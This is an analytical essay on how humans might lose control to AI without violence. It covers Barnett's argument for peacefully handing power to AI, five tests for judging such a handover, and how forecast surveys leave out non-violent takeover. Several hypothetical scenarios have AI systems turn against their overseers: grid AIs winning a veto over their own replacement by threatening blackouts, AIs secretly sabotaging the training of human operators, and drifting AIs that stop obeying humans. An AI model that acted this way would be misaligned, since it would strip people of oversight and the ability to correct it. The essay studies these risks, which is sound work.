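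Governments have begun to delegate openly too. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to prevent corruption. Kulveit and colleagues list incorruptible officials among the attractions of AI. But Rama remained responsible for setting up and running the system, so a person could still correct or remove it. The appointment shows that a government was willing to give AI a formal role, but not how much authority Diella had in practice. Officials elsewhere who approve AI recommendations without reading them may have delegated more authority without announcing it.

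### Which step is weakest

AI might never replace nearly all human work. In the McKinsey study *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They expect about 11 million workers to need new occupations. But a ten-year forecast is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, and the simplified wage model also includes a good period before the collapse.

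Much of the argument holds even if AI doesn't fully replace human workers. In the tax example, the government lost most of its dependence on wages while people still earned half as much as before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, institutions could drift away from those values while people still have jobs. Only the most extreme outcome, in which people can't meet their basic needs, seems to require that almost nobody's labour is worth buying.

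People are unlikely to miss a gradual loss of control entirely, since economists already track the effects of AI on jobs and researchers publish warnings about disempowerment. More plausibly, people would notice the trend but miss the point at which it becomes hard to reverse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. The argument doesn't depend on people failing to notice, however, because they can see a danger and still be unable to agree on what to do about it.

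That makes coordination more important. A country that limits AI gives up some of AI's benefits, and the more it gives up, the stronger its incentive to evade the rules. In the tax example, a country that refused AI would have an economy a third the size of a rival that accepted it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose citizens had the least influence would become the most powerful.

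Governments do sometimes solve such problems. Scientists suggested in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, as Chin recounts. But countries could protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators, and agreeing to limit AI would be harder if it also meant giving up wealth or military strength. It therefore seems quite plausible that governments would fail to coordinate for some years, though this would be a catastrophe only if people couldn't recover afterwards.

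Irreversibility seems to be the weakest step, because it requires people to lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes an explanation of how this could happen. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and eventually they can't challenge AI's decisions.

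Each of these changes makes recovery harder but not impossible. A government whose officials have forgotten how to run a pension system could train new ones over several years while the AI kept paying pensions. It might use AI to teach them. Countries that had delegated less could supply experts and show that a system less reliant on AI worked.

Recovery would be much less likely if somebody could prevent it by force. An automated army and police force could protect the existing order even if most citizens and many officials wanted to change it. So replacing soldiers and police officers would probably do more to make the loss of control irreversible than replacing a far larger number of office workers.

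## Judging whether a peaceful loss of control is a catastrophe

Humans could permanently lose control of AI and still live long, comfortable lives. Some authors would call this an existential catastrophe because people would never regain their say in the future. Others would welcome it, especially if the AI systems had good lives too. The answer partly depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. If it means a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a future that humans cannot influence may well qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Bales quotes, covers the potential of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. That could include AI, so a thriving AI civilisation might not be a catastrophe under this definition.

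### The case for a peaceful transfer of power

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, gives the fullest defence of such a future. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority but go on living alongside AI systems under a shared legal system. Barnett does not count a transfer of power as peaceful if AI systems later turn on humans, subvert the law so that people lose all their rights, steal enough to leave people very poor, or make the climate unlivable.

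In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Barnett calls it morally bad for AI to take power by force, but he thinks the result will probably be good, or at least neutral, if people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes.

Barnett compares humanity to the landed aristocracy of the 18th century. Beren Millidge had used the aristocracy's decline to argue that owning wealth would not keep humans in power. Barnett accepts this but points out that many aristocrats prospered while their class lost its dominance, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Some did very well by investing in industry. Many had more to gain from joining the industrial revolution than from acting together to delay it, which they might have been able to do. Humans could similarly live on the wealth that AI creates, or even join the AI systems by uploading their minds onto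 computers.

Industrialisation also benefited people who were not aristocrats, and their gains mattered morally. The comparison therefore works best if AI systems have interests that matter too. Barnett thinks advanced ones probably will. Consciousness is widespread among animals, which suggests that it serves a function and might arise in AI systems that behave in similar ways. Barnett also leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is how far beings get what they prefer, so an AI's preferences could count even if it did not feel pleasure and pain as people do. Parents let their children gain adult freedoms and become powerful, and Barnett sees no reason to deny the same to an AI with a comparable mind.

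Barnett also imagines parents who have a genetically engineered child purely to serve them. The law protects the child from abuse but gives it no independence. If the child develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents rewrite its preferences. Most people would find this horrifying, but Barnett thinks many researchers propose something very similar when they talk about aligning AI. He accepts that governments should extend freedoms to AI cautiously and restrict systems that behave dangerously.

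In a later essay, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett compares humans today to hunter-gatherers at the beginning of agriculture. Many hunter-gatherer cultures disappeared, often violently, and for the people in them, this was the end of the world. But humanity survived. Barnett expects most of what is valuable in the future to happen among digital people, so he considers human extinction very bad, but not the end of all value.

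Barnett also doubts that stopping an AI takeover would secure human control for billions of years. Barnett argues that if humans would eventually lose control anyway, prevention only delays the loss for a very short time by astronomical standards. This argument weakens those that depend on an enormous human future. But it makes the choice of successor more important, and extra time could help people choose well.

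### Objections to Barnett's argument

In a comment on Barnett's 2025 post, Lukas Finnveden objects that the aristocracy lost ground to people who earned wages, and AI systems might be unable to earn them. Humans would start out owning all the wealth, and developers could make so many copies of AI systems that wages would fall to the cost of running them. Barnett replies that freed slaves gained some independence through paid work despite starting with almost nothing. AI systems might also earn more than their running costs until they saturated the labour market, or for longer if regulation limited their numbers. If Finnveden is right, lawful trade would shift power slowly, and a rapid shift would be a reason to look for gifts, manipulation or threats.

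Guillaume Corlouer questions the moral status of AI, since a system might have sophisticated abilities without conscious experience. Its preferences might then not matter for their own sake, and humans would have given up their influence for nobody's benefit. Another commenter points out that developers shape what AI systems prefer. If a government gave a current chatbot legal rights, its developer could ask it to sign them away, and it would probably agree.

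Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is harsher. He says that at least one of the people behind Mechanize does not believe in consciousness, values any AI that has goals, and therefore sees the demise of humans as no great loss. This does not fit Barnett's published position well, since he argues that advanced AI will probably be conscious and describes human extinction as very bad. Barnett acknowledges that he could profit from faster AI development but says that his views are older than his company.

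In July 2024, Barnett wrote in the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that if AI systems lawfully outcompeted humans and accumulated almost all wealth, this would be much better than a violent takeover and "not very bad" by itself. He conceded that a peaceful future could still be worthless, for example if AI systems built a civilisation across many galaxies in which nobody was conscious except perhaps a few humans on Earth. He did not think this likely.

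Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that an AI-driven world was probably desirable in the end, but a non-violent takeover still alarmed him. Some such worlds may be better than others, and he thought humans should take responsibility for which one they create. He also described how a legal transfer of power could end in catastrophe. AI systems that gained power peacefully might conclude that humans use too many resources. They could then use legitimate means to reduce human rights, cull the population and leave a few people in something like a nature reserve.

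Barnett's 2025 definition would probably exclude the nature reserve, since under it a transfer is not peaceful if AI systems later turn hostile. This makes the definition hard to apply in advance, because when humans hand over power, a transfer that will end in a nature reserve may look exactly like one that will end in comfortable coexistence.

In response to Cotton-Barratt, Barnett described silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do. He saw no reason to object if they lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth. Anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by other AI systems should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between those systems and the robots. Ability is one candidate, since robots with exactly human abilities could not permanently outwit everyone else. People could still compete with them, outvote them or change the law, but might have none of these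 options with a far more capable AI.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots, and various other AI systems, should be free to gain wealth lawfully. His concern was what humans, as the creators of these systems, owe the future. He imagined a large nursery of babies who an oracle said would become extremely influential. It would be right to raise them with unusual care, even though they would have every right to their influence as adults.

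Erich Grunewald raised the example of the Neanderthals, who died out largely because of *Homo sapiens* even though violence also hurt those who used it and no single human was in charge. Barnett agreed that the example shows a more capable population sometimes displaces another, but said it doesn't show that this happens by default.

### Five tests

Barnett and the critics apply several standards, often without separating them. Five questions can help to show what they disagree about.

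*Did people consent, and how good was their consent?* Barnett uses this test when he objects to AI taking power against the wishes of human society, as does Carlsmith when he excludes voluntary transfers from loss of control. Good consent requires accurate information, a tolerable alternative and freedom from coercion.

*Was the transfer legal?* Barnett gives this a lot of weight, particularly when he describes AI systems that beat humans "fair and square". But a legal transfer can still be a disaster, as in Cotton-Barratt's nature reserve example, where nobody breaks the law. Legality also protects people only while the laws themselves do, and AI systems that help to write laws could make almost anything legal.

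*How well do people live?* Mohseni compares people's welfare with its level before AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people could lose even the means to feed themselves, which is absolute rather than relative disempowerment. Barnett applies this test too, by excluding severe impoverishment from his definition of a peaceful transfer. Average welfare can mislead if a few rich owners live well and everyone else does not.

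*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* relies most on reversibility, meaning whether people could change their minds. It applies this standard even if people survive and prosper. An assessor can check whether people still have effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

*Do human values still shape the future?* Cotton-Barratt's concern about which AI-driven world humans create comes closest to this test. Bales's concept of disenfranchisement sets a stricter standard because it concerns whether humans themselves have influence. An AI could pursue everything people value and still ignore what they say. Barnett rejects the assumption that the future must serve human values to be good.

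None of these tests includes what AI systems gain or lose. If AI systems are conscious, or if their preferences matter, the benefits to them could justify a transfer that fails a test. Human power is also not always worth defending. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

Reversibility matters partly because people make mistakes. Suppose a permanent handover has a 90 percent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of leading to one worth nothing, so its average value is 90. If humans could undo a bad result and still reach a future worth 50, the average would be 95. Keeping this option could make the good future less valuable, for instance if human oversight slowed medical research. In this example, the option is worth keeping unless it reduces the value of the good future by more than about 5.6.

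Some philosophers would object to a permanent handover even if no mistake ever occurred. Bales discusses Philip Pettit's view that one party can dominate another simply by being able to interfere at will, even if it never does. People who lived well under an AI they could not remove would still depend entirely on its goodwill. Barnett could reply that every individual already depends on a society strong enough to crush them. But individuals can usually find allies within their society, and humans might have none among the AI systems.

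The following table applies the tests to three cases.

| Test | Concession under threat of ruin | Lawful purchase of farmland | Handover to AI that shares human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Fails if the AI used coercion | Sellers consent, but people who lose their food do not | Passes for those who agree freely; later generations have no say |
| Legality | Depends on whether the AI may withdraw its work | Passes | Passes |
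| Human welfare | Depends on what humans keep | Fails | Probably passes |
| Reversibility | Fails once humans can no longer refuse further demands | Fails for those who die; otherwise depends on the government | Fails if the handover is permanent |
| Human values | Depends on what humans can still decide | Fails | Passes unless values drift |

### A concession under threat of ruin

In the scenario where AI systems run a country's power grid, ministers give those systems a veto over their successors to avoid a long blackout. Whether the ministers consented depends on what counts as coercion.

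Kiener's *Coercion* explains that coercion makes consent invalid, for example when someone forces a patient to agree to a medical procedure. Gauthier's *Just Bargains* notes that nearly all social theorists accept this but disagree about what coercion is. A robber who demands "your money or your life" clearly coerces the victim, but it is less clear whether a strong party coerces a weak one merely by driving a hard bargain.

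A bad disagreement point does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient who will die without surgery can validly agree to an operation, because the surgeon did not cause her illness and is offering to make her better off. Handing money to a robber is different, because the robber makes the victim worse off and then demands payment to stop.

Many philosophers therefore distinguish threats, which would leave someone worse off than some baseline, from offers, which would leave them better off. The baseline is hard to choose. Alan Wertheimer considers what would normally happen, what the person expects to happen, and what the person is morally entitled to. Robert Nozick sets the baseline by people's prior rights, although David Zimmerman notes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that some philosophers would also consider overall welfare.

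The power grid normally runs, and citizens expect it to, so by either of these baselines the AI systems have made a threat. The answer is less certain if the baseline is rights. If the systems are equipment that belongs to the electricity company, they have no right to stop. If the law lets them sell their labour as they choose, as Barnett proposes, refusing to work looks more like a strike. The government would then face a very hard bargain, but the same demand might count as an offer rather than a threat, and so might not be coercion.

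Zimmerman also considers how the weaker party came to be in such a bad position. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a miserable job that will keep him from starving. The offer improves the man's situation, but it is coercive because the factory owner is keeping him from better jobs at home. If a factory owner who had no part in the kidnapping makes the same offer, it is exploitative rather than coercive.

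The grid systems would resemble the kidnapper if they had secretly blocked the training of human operators or sabotaged older equipment. They would resemble the other factory owner if the government had saved money by letting its operators retire. In that case the ministers' consent might be valid, but the terms could still be unfair. An assessor should investigate who made refusal so harmful, as well as how harmful it was.

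Coercion is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion describes the traditional defence that state coercion prevents violence and makes cooperation possible. An AI that used threats to keep the peace could offer the same defence. The defence is stronger when the people under threat can change the rules, and an AI's veto over successor systems would make the rules harder to change.

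The other tests could give a more favourable result. In the earlier example of an AI almost certain to win a war, humans could get at most 24 percent of resources. If technology had made resources ten times as productive, humans with that share would pass the welfare test, even though they had agreed under threat. They would be richer than their parents but would still have a strong moral claim to take the veto back, and they might have no way to do so.

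### AI systems that lawfully buy the farmland

In the discussion on Kulveit's page, a commenter asked Barnett about a disaster without lawbreaking or violence, in which AI systems buy agricultural land for other purposes and, over months or years, large numbers of people become unable to provide for themselves. Another commenter worried that AI systems could come to own everything, including all water rights, because nobody had insisted on a minimum standard of living for humans.

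Each sale could be voluntary. Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people, and an AI-run firm will pay \$50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A farmer who wants to keep growing food on it has to match that rent, which adds \$10,000 a year to the cost of feeding each person. Someone who lives on \$8,000 a year from shares could not afford that, however cheap medicine and computing had become.

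Something similar may have happened without AI. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that food was not exceptionally scarce during the Bengal famine of 1943, and that rural labourers starved because the price of rice rose much faster than their wages. Other scholars give more weight to crop losses, but by the mechanism Sen described, people can starve even when everyone respects property rights.

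Barnett answered that such an outcome would be bad whether humans or AI caused it. So in his view, a legal outcome can still be bad if people's welfare suffers. But he thinks this one is unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that people's material needs would be easy to meet. He expects people to live on dividends, interest, asset sales, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives and jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

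The example's numbers support part of this reply. A 20 percent tax on the rent from five hectares of solar panels would raise \$50,000, enough to rent a hectare of farmland and feed five people. Rescue would be affordable, but a government would have to choose it and be able to collect the tax. The commenter who raised the farmland case replied that society should not make more than 90 percent of people depend on welfare or charity to survive. People who had lost their bargaining power might be unable to insist on support.

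Consent does not settle the matter either, since the people who went hungry took no part in the sales.

This case need not involve loss of control. If parliament could still tax the firms, restrict land purchases or take land back, humans would have chosen to let people starve. That would be a moral catastrophe, but parliament could still stop it. The case becomes a loss of control if the AI systems can block such laws, or if the state depends on the systems so heavily that parliament is afraid to act.

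### A deliberate handover to AI that shares human values

Some people already want AI to take over from humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a September 2025 symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a 2015 attempt to found Way of the Future, a religion centred on the worship of an AI godhead. It says that a similar ideology might persuade people to let AI set humanity's goals.

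A handover to AI systems that share human values is easier to defend. Suppose citizens debate the plan for years, approve it by a large majority and go on to live very well. The handover meets the criteria of legality, welfare and values, and most people have consented. If nobody can ever undo it, it fails on reversibility. Someone who judges the handover only by its results may approve of it, while someone who values self-government in its own right may call it a catastrophe.

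The phrase "human values" also leaves open whose values the AI would serve. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AI might take over, while an aligned one would give enormous power to the people whose goals it pursued. It argues that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. A handover to an AI that answered to everyone could avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on how the AI should settle their disagreements.

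AI systems' values could also change after the handover. Barnett once described a scenario in which humans retire and cede power to AI systems that are only slightly misaligned. The systems work for humans at first, but competition and cultural change gradually alter their values until they decide to stop obeying humans, who end up disempowered or extinct. This is still his best guess about how AI could go wrong, which is a strong reason not to make even a friendly handover permanent.

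Stable AI values could also cause problems. Barnett points out that an AI aligned to one person might keep serving that person's old preferences after they had changed. Similarly, an AI that kept society's values from 2040 might resist the moral views of 2100. Many people in 1800 accepted slavery, and few of their descendants would want a government that had preserved those values.

### Consent on behalf of later generations

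Later generations cannot consent to a handover that happens before they are born. Barnett compares this with the start of farming, when people changed the world for all their descendants with little idea of the consequences. He thinks they made a good trade. He also acknowledges that only a few people are now deciding whether to develop advanced AI.

Not every decision can require the consent of people who do not yet exist, or nobody could found a city or write a constitution. But approval in hindsight is weak evidence that a decision was right. Most people who praise agriculture today descend from farmers, while many hunter-gatherer cultures whose members might have disagreed no longer exist. After a handover of control, the approval might come from AI systems, or from people whose opinions AI had shaped.

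Agriculture was also hard to reverse, since today's population could not live by hunting and gathering. But later generations could still change who owned the land, how they farmed it and who governed them. A permanent handover could take away such choices too.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting their choices. A generation that permanently gave up self-government would do something similar, and would bind its descendants too. The comparison is imperfect, since a benevolent AI might leave people free in their private lives.

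In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could decide for itself. A handover to AI could have a similar time limit, after which people could review the results and choose whether to renew it.

Such a vote would express real consent only if people could refuse and enforce their refusal. They would need information from sources that the AI systems did not control because, as Bales notes, AI could gain influence by shaping what people believe and want. They would also need officials who could take over, and soldiers and police who would obey those officials. Keeping all of this in place would make the handover more expensive and less complete than advocates of an AI successor may want.

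## Writing forecast questions that count non-violent outcomes

Many published probabilities of AI disaster answer questions that leave out a peaceful loss of control. A question about mass death would not count a country that gave its power-grid AI a veto, or one that could not take back control of its pensions policy from an AI, if nobody died. A low forecast of mass death is therefore weak evidence that humans will stay in control.

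### Thresholds of deaths and economic collapse

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

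According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The medians for 2050 were 1 and 5 percent. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

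The remaining 90 percent in the rapid scenario includes futures in which AI serves people well. It also includes any future in which AI systems own nearly everything and nobody can overrule them, as long as few people die, so it is not a forecast of safety.

A lower threshold does little to fix this. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes \$100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. A software fault that shut down ports for a month could meet the threshold even if engineers then regained full control. The veto that ministers granted to prevent a blackout would not meet it, because the concession prevented the damage.

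One LEAP question concerned political power rather than harm. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Forecasters can evidently answer questions about political power when an outside body publishes a suitable classification. But this question would count a new dictatorship even if the dictator fully controlled its AI systems, and it could miss the loss of control in a country that still held elections but whose officials could no longer overrule AI.

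Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used economic collapse as a threshold in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world output stayed below \$1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about \$100 trillion, and an economy run by AI could be far larger, so this definition would exclude most peaceful losses of control.

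The same 22 people answered several other questions, so comparing their answers can show how much the wording matters.

| Question | Median of worried group | Median of sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of a wider set of harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of these wider harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
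| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The wider harms were extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Including them raised the sceptics' forecast for this century about 63-fold, while the worried group's forecast less than doubled. The two groups disagreed much more about near-total destruction before 2100 than about whether AI would ever do severe harm.

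The question about displacement comes closest to loss of control. It set a high standard, since AI had to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. Someone who held all the median views of the worried group would see about a 50 percent chance of displacement by 2045, but only a 35 percent chance of extinction, a halved population or widespread misery before 2100. That person would therefore see at least a 15 percent chance of displacement without any of those harms. The calculation is rough, because no real participant need hold all the median views, but it suggests that even worried experts saw a substantial chance of this outcome.

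However, displacement is not always loss of control. Josh Rosenberg, one of the researchers, later said that the wording would include a future in which people choose to defer to AI advisers, and that it was unclear how to treat one in which people merged with AI. Some participants did not regard displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

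Rosenberg explained that the researchers first wanted to define existential catastrophe to include a permanent dystopia. They could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether one had occurred, so they limited the definition to extinction and collapse. This problem is common with peaceful outcomes. Forecast questions tend to leave out authority because it is harder to measure than deaths or economic output.

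### What respondents mean by "disempowerment"

A forecast question about disempowerment doesn't need a death toll, but people disagree about what the word means. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave probabilities from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

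Some respondents explained how they had interpreted the question. One did not count futures in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survived, and treated a deliberate handover to an AI successor as a separate case. A third put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought the resulting future might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

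Two attendees who agreed about the future could therefore have given different numbers. If both saw a 10 percent chance of a permanent handover to AI that shared human values, one might have counted it in their answer and the other left it out. The question also combined two outcomes, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 25 percent is extinction rather than disempowerment.

The figure also comes from an unusual group. A commenter objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they held similar views, and the organisers accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. People who doubt AI is dangerous have little reason to attend.

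A larger series of surveys has the opposite problem, because its wording may discourage respondents from counting peaceful outcomes. Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in the organization's *FAQ*. One question asked them to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of very capable AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and gave human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The median for that category in 2022 was 5 percent. A respondent who expected people to live comfortably under AI rule could have put that future in any of the five categories.

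In another version, Grace asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About half of the 2023 respondents put the probability at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticised the framing. The word "similarly" probably excludes many peaceful outcomes, since someone who expects people to live well after losing control may not consider that as severe as extinction.

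Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in 2023. Depending on how they asked the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2022, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the difference, but mentioning loss of control may also have made disaster easier to imagine.

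Even the answer format can change forecasts enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an experiment that the institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they gave it as odds, after seeing examples of the odds of other events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The participants were members of the public, and experts may be less affected. Still, a difference between forecasts should not be attributed to a change in the question's wording if the answer format could explain it.

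### Thresholds that mix many kinds of harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) defined catastrophe much more broadly, as more than 1 million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Assuming nobody took additional precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

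This definition can include a peaceful loss of control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists democratic norms and human rights among the ten areas of harm. It also defines loss of human agency and autonomy, one of the 24 risks, to include delegating key decisions to AI in ways that could disempower people.

The results don't give a probability of non-violent loss of control, though. The experts gave an 18 percent chance of catastrophe from the centralisation of power, but this risk mainly concerns people and organisations that own powerful AI. The financial threshold alone could also explain much of the Delphi result. In the LEAP survey, experts gave a 62 percent chance of an event with 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these answers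 imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031, which is similar to many of the Delphi estimates even though the LEAP question included no intangible harms.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They also note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Those tournaments also had different forecasters, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

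The five-year limit is another reason not to use the Delphi figures for gradual disempowerment. Someone who expected humans to lose control of institutions between 2035 and 2070 could have given a low probability for 2030 without contradicting that view.

### How many people would die in a takeover

A forecaster can show the peaceful part of the risk by giving separate probabilities for takeover and for mass death. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent. Of those 20 points, 11 came from takeover and the remaining 9 came from other causes, such as more destructive wars. His estimates therefore imply that most people would survive in about half of all takeovers.

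Christiano also gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years. That figure was the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for other mistakes such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist who wanted one number for Christiano's view of AI risk could have chosen 20, 22 or 46 percent. Christiano warned that his numbers were very imprecise and changed from day to day.

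In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail to follow.

An AI that had all the power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have such a motive, either because it cared a little or because others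 would reward it. He also gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing to expand. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that people would be safe from industrial growth. After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives, he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15 percent.

Greenblatt adds the chance that the AI would actively want people dead, and the chance that it would kill many of them in order to win or keep power. This brings the total risk of extinction to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

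$$0.25 + (0.75 \times 0.35) \approx 0.51$$

These estimates apply only to what Greenblatt calls takeover, in which AI systems seriously violate their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. He excludes power that they acquire through payment or trade with humans if they largely keep their side of the deals. An AI that lawfully bought most of the world's assets would not count, nor would obedient systems to which people had delegated every important decision. Applying the 50 percent figure to all forms of loss of control would probably overestimate the deaths.

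Greenblatt used a broader definition in an earlier discussion with Rosenberg, where he said that extinction and economic collapse covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. They did not cover, for example, a case in which AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually acquire most power and resources. He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad this would be. He has therefore counted peaceful economic dominance for one purpose and excluded it for another. Both choices are reasonable, but readers cannot combine the resulting numbers.

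Greenblatt's definition of death is also unusual because it includes cases in which an AI makes people extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. These people would still be counted as alive in a census, and they might report being happy in a survey.

John Clark Levin expects outcomes to cluster more at the extremes, with either very few deaths or almost no survivors. His overall estimates, which are not conditional on takeover, are as follows.

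| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| It kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| It kills everyone, or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Levin argues that people would fight rather than let industrial growth kill them, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this with air accidents, which rarely kill around half the passengers.

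From these estimates, Levin calculates that about 89 percent of people would die in a takeover. The figure follows if takeover happens only in the 37 percent of cases where more than 1 percent of people die, and if half the population dies on average in the middle group. Expected deaths are then 29 + 4 = 33 points out of 37. This calculation leaves out bloodless takeovers. If 10 of the 63 points in the first row were peaceful takeovers, the expected share of people who die in a takeover would fall to 33 out of 47, or about 70 percent.

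Levin's argument about resistance is also strongest when the danger is obvious. People would probably fight an AI that was about to boil the oceans, but they might not fight one that asked for slightly more computing power each year, because no single request would be worth a war.

### One set of beliefs and three headline figures

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI by 2100, and divides that chance among five routes. The last three columns show which routes would count under three questions. The first is whether AI will kill more than 10 percent of people. The second is whether misaligned AI will seize effectively all power, not counting deals that the AI honours. The third is whether humans will lose control by any route.

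| Route to loss of control | Chance | Mass death | Seizure of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent seizure with mass death | 6% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Seizure with few deaths | 4% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Concessions under threat, in deals the AI honours | 7% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Lawful trade and gradual delegation | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deliberate handover | 3% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Headline figure | | 6% | 10% | 30% |

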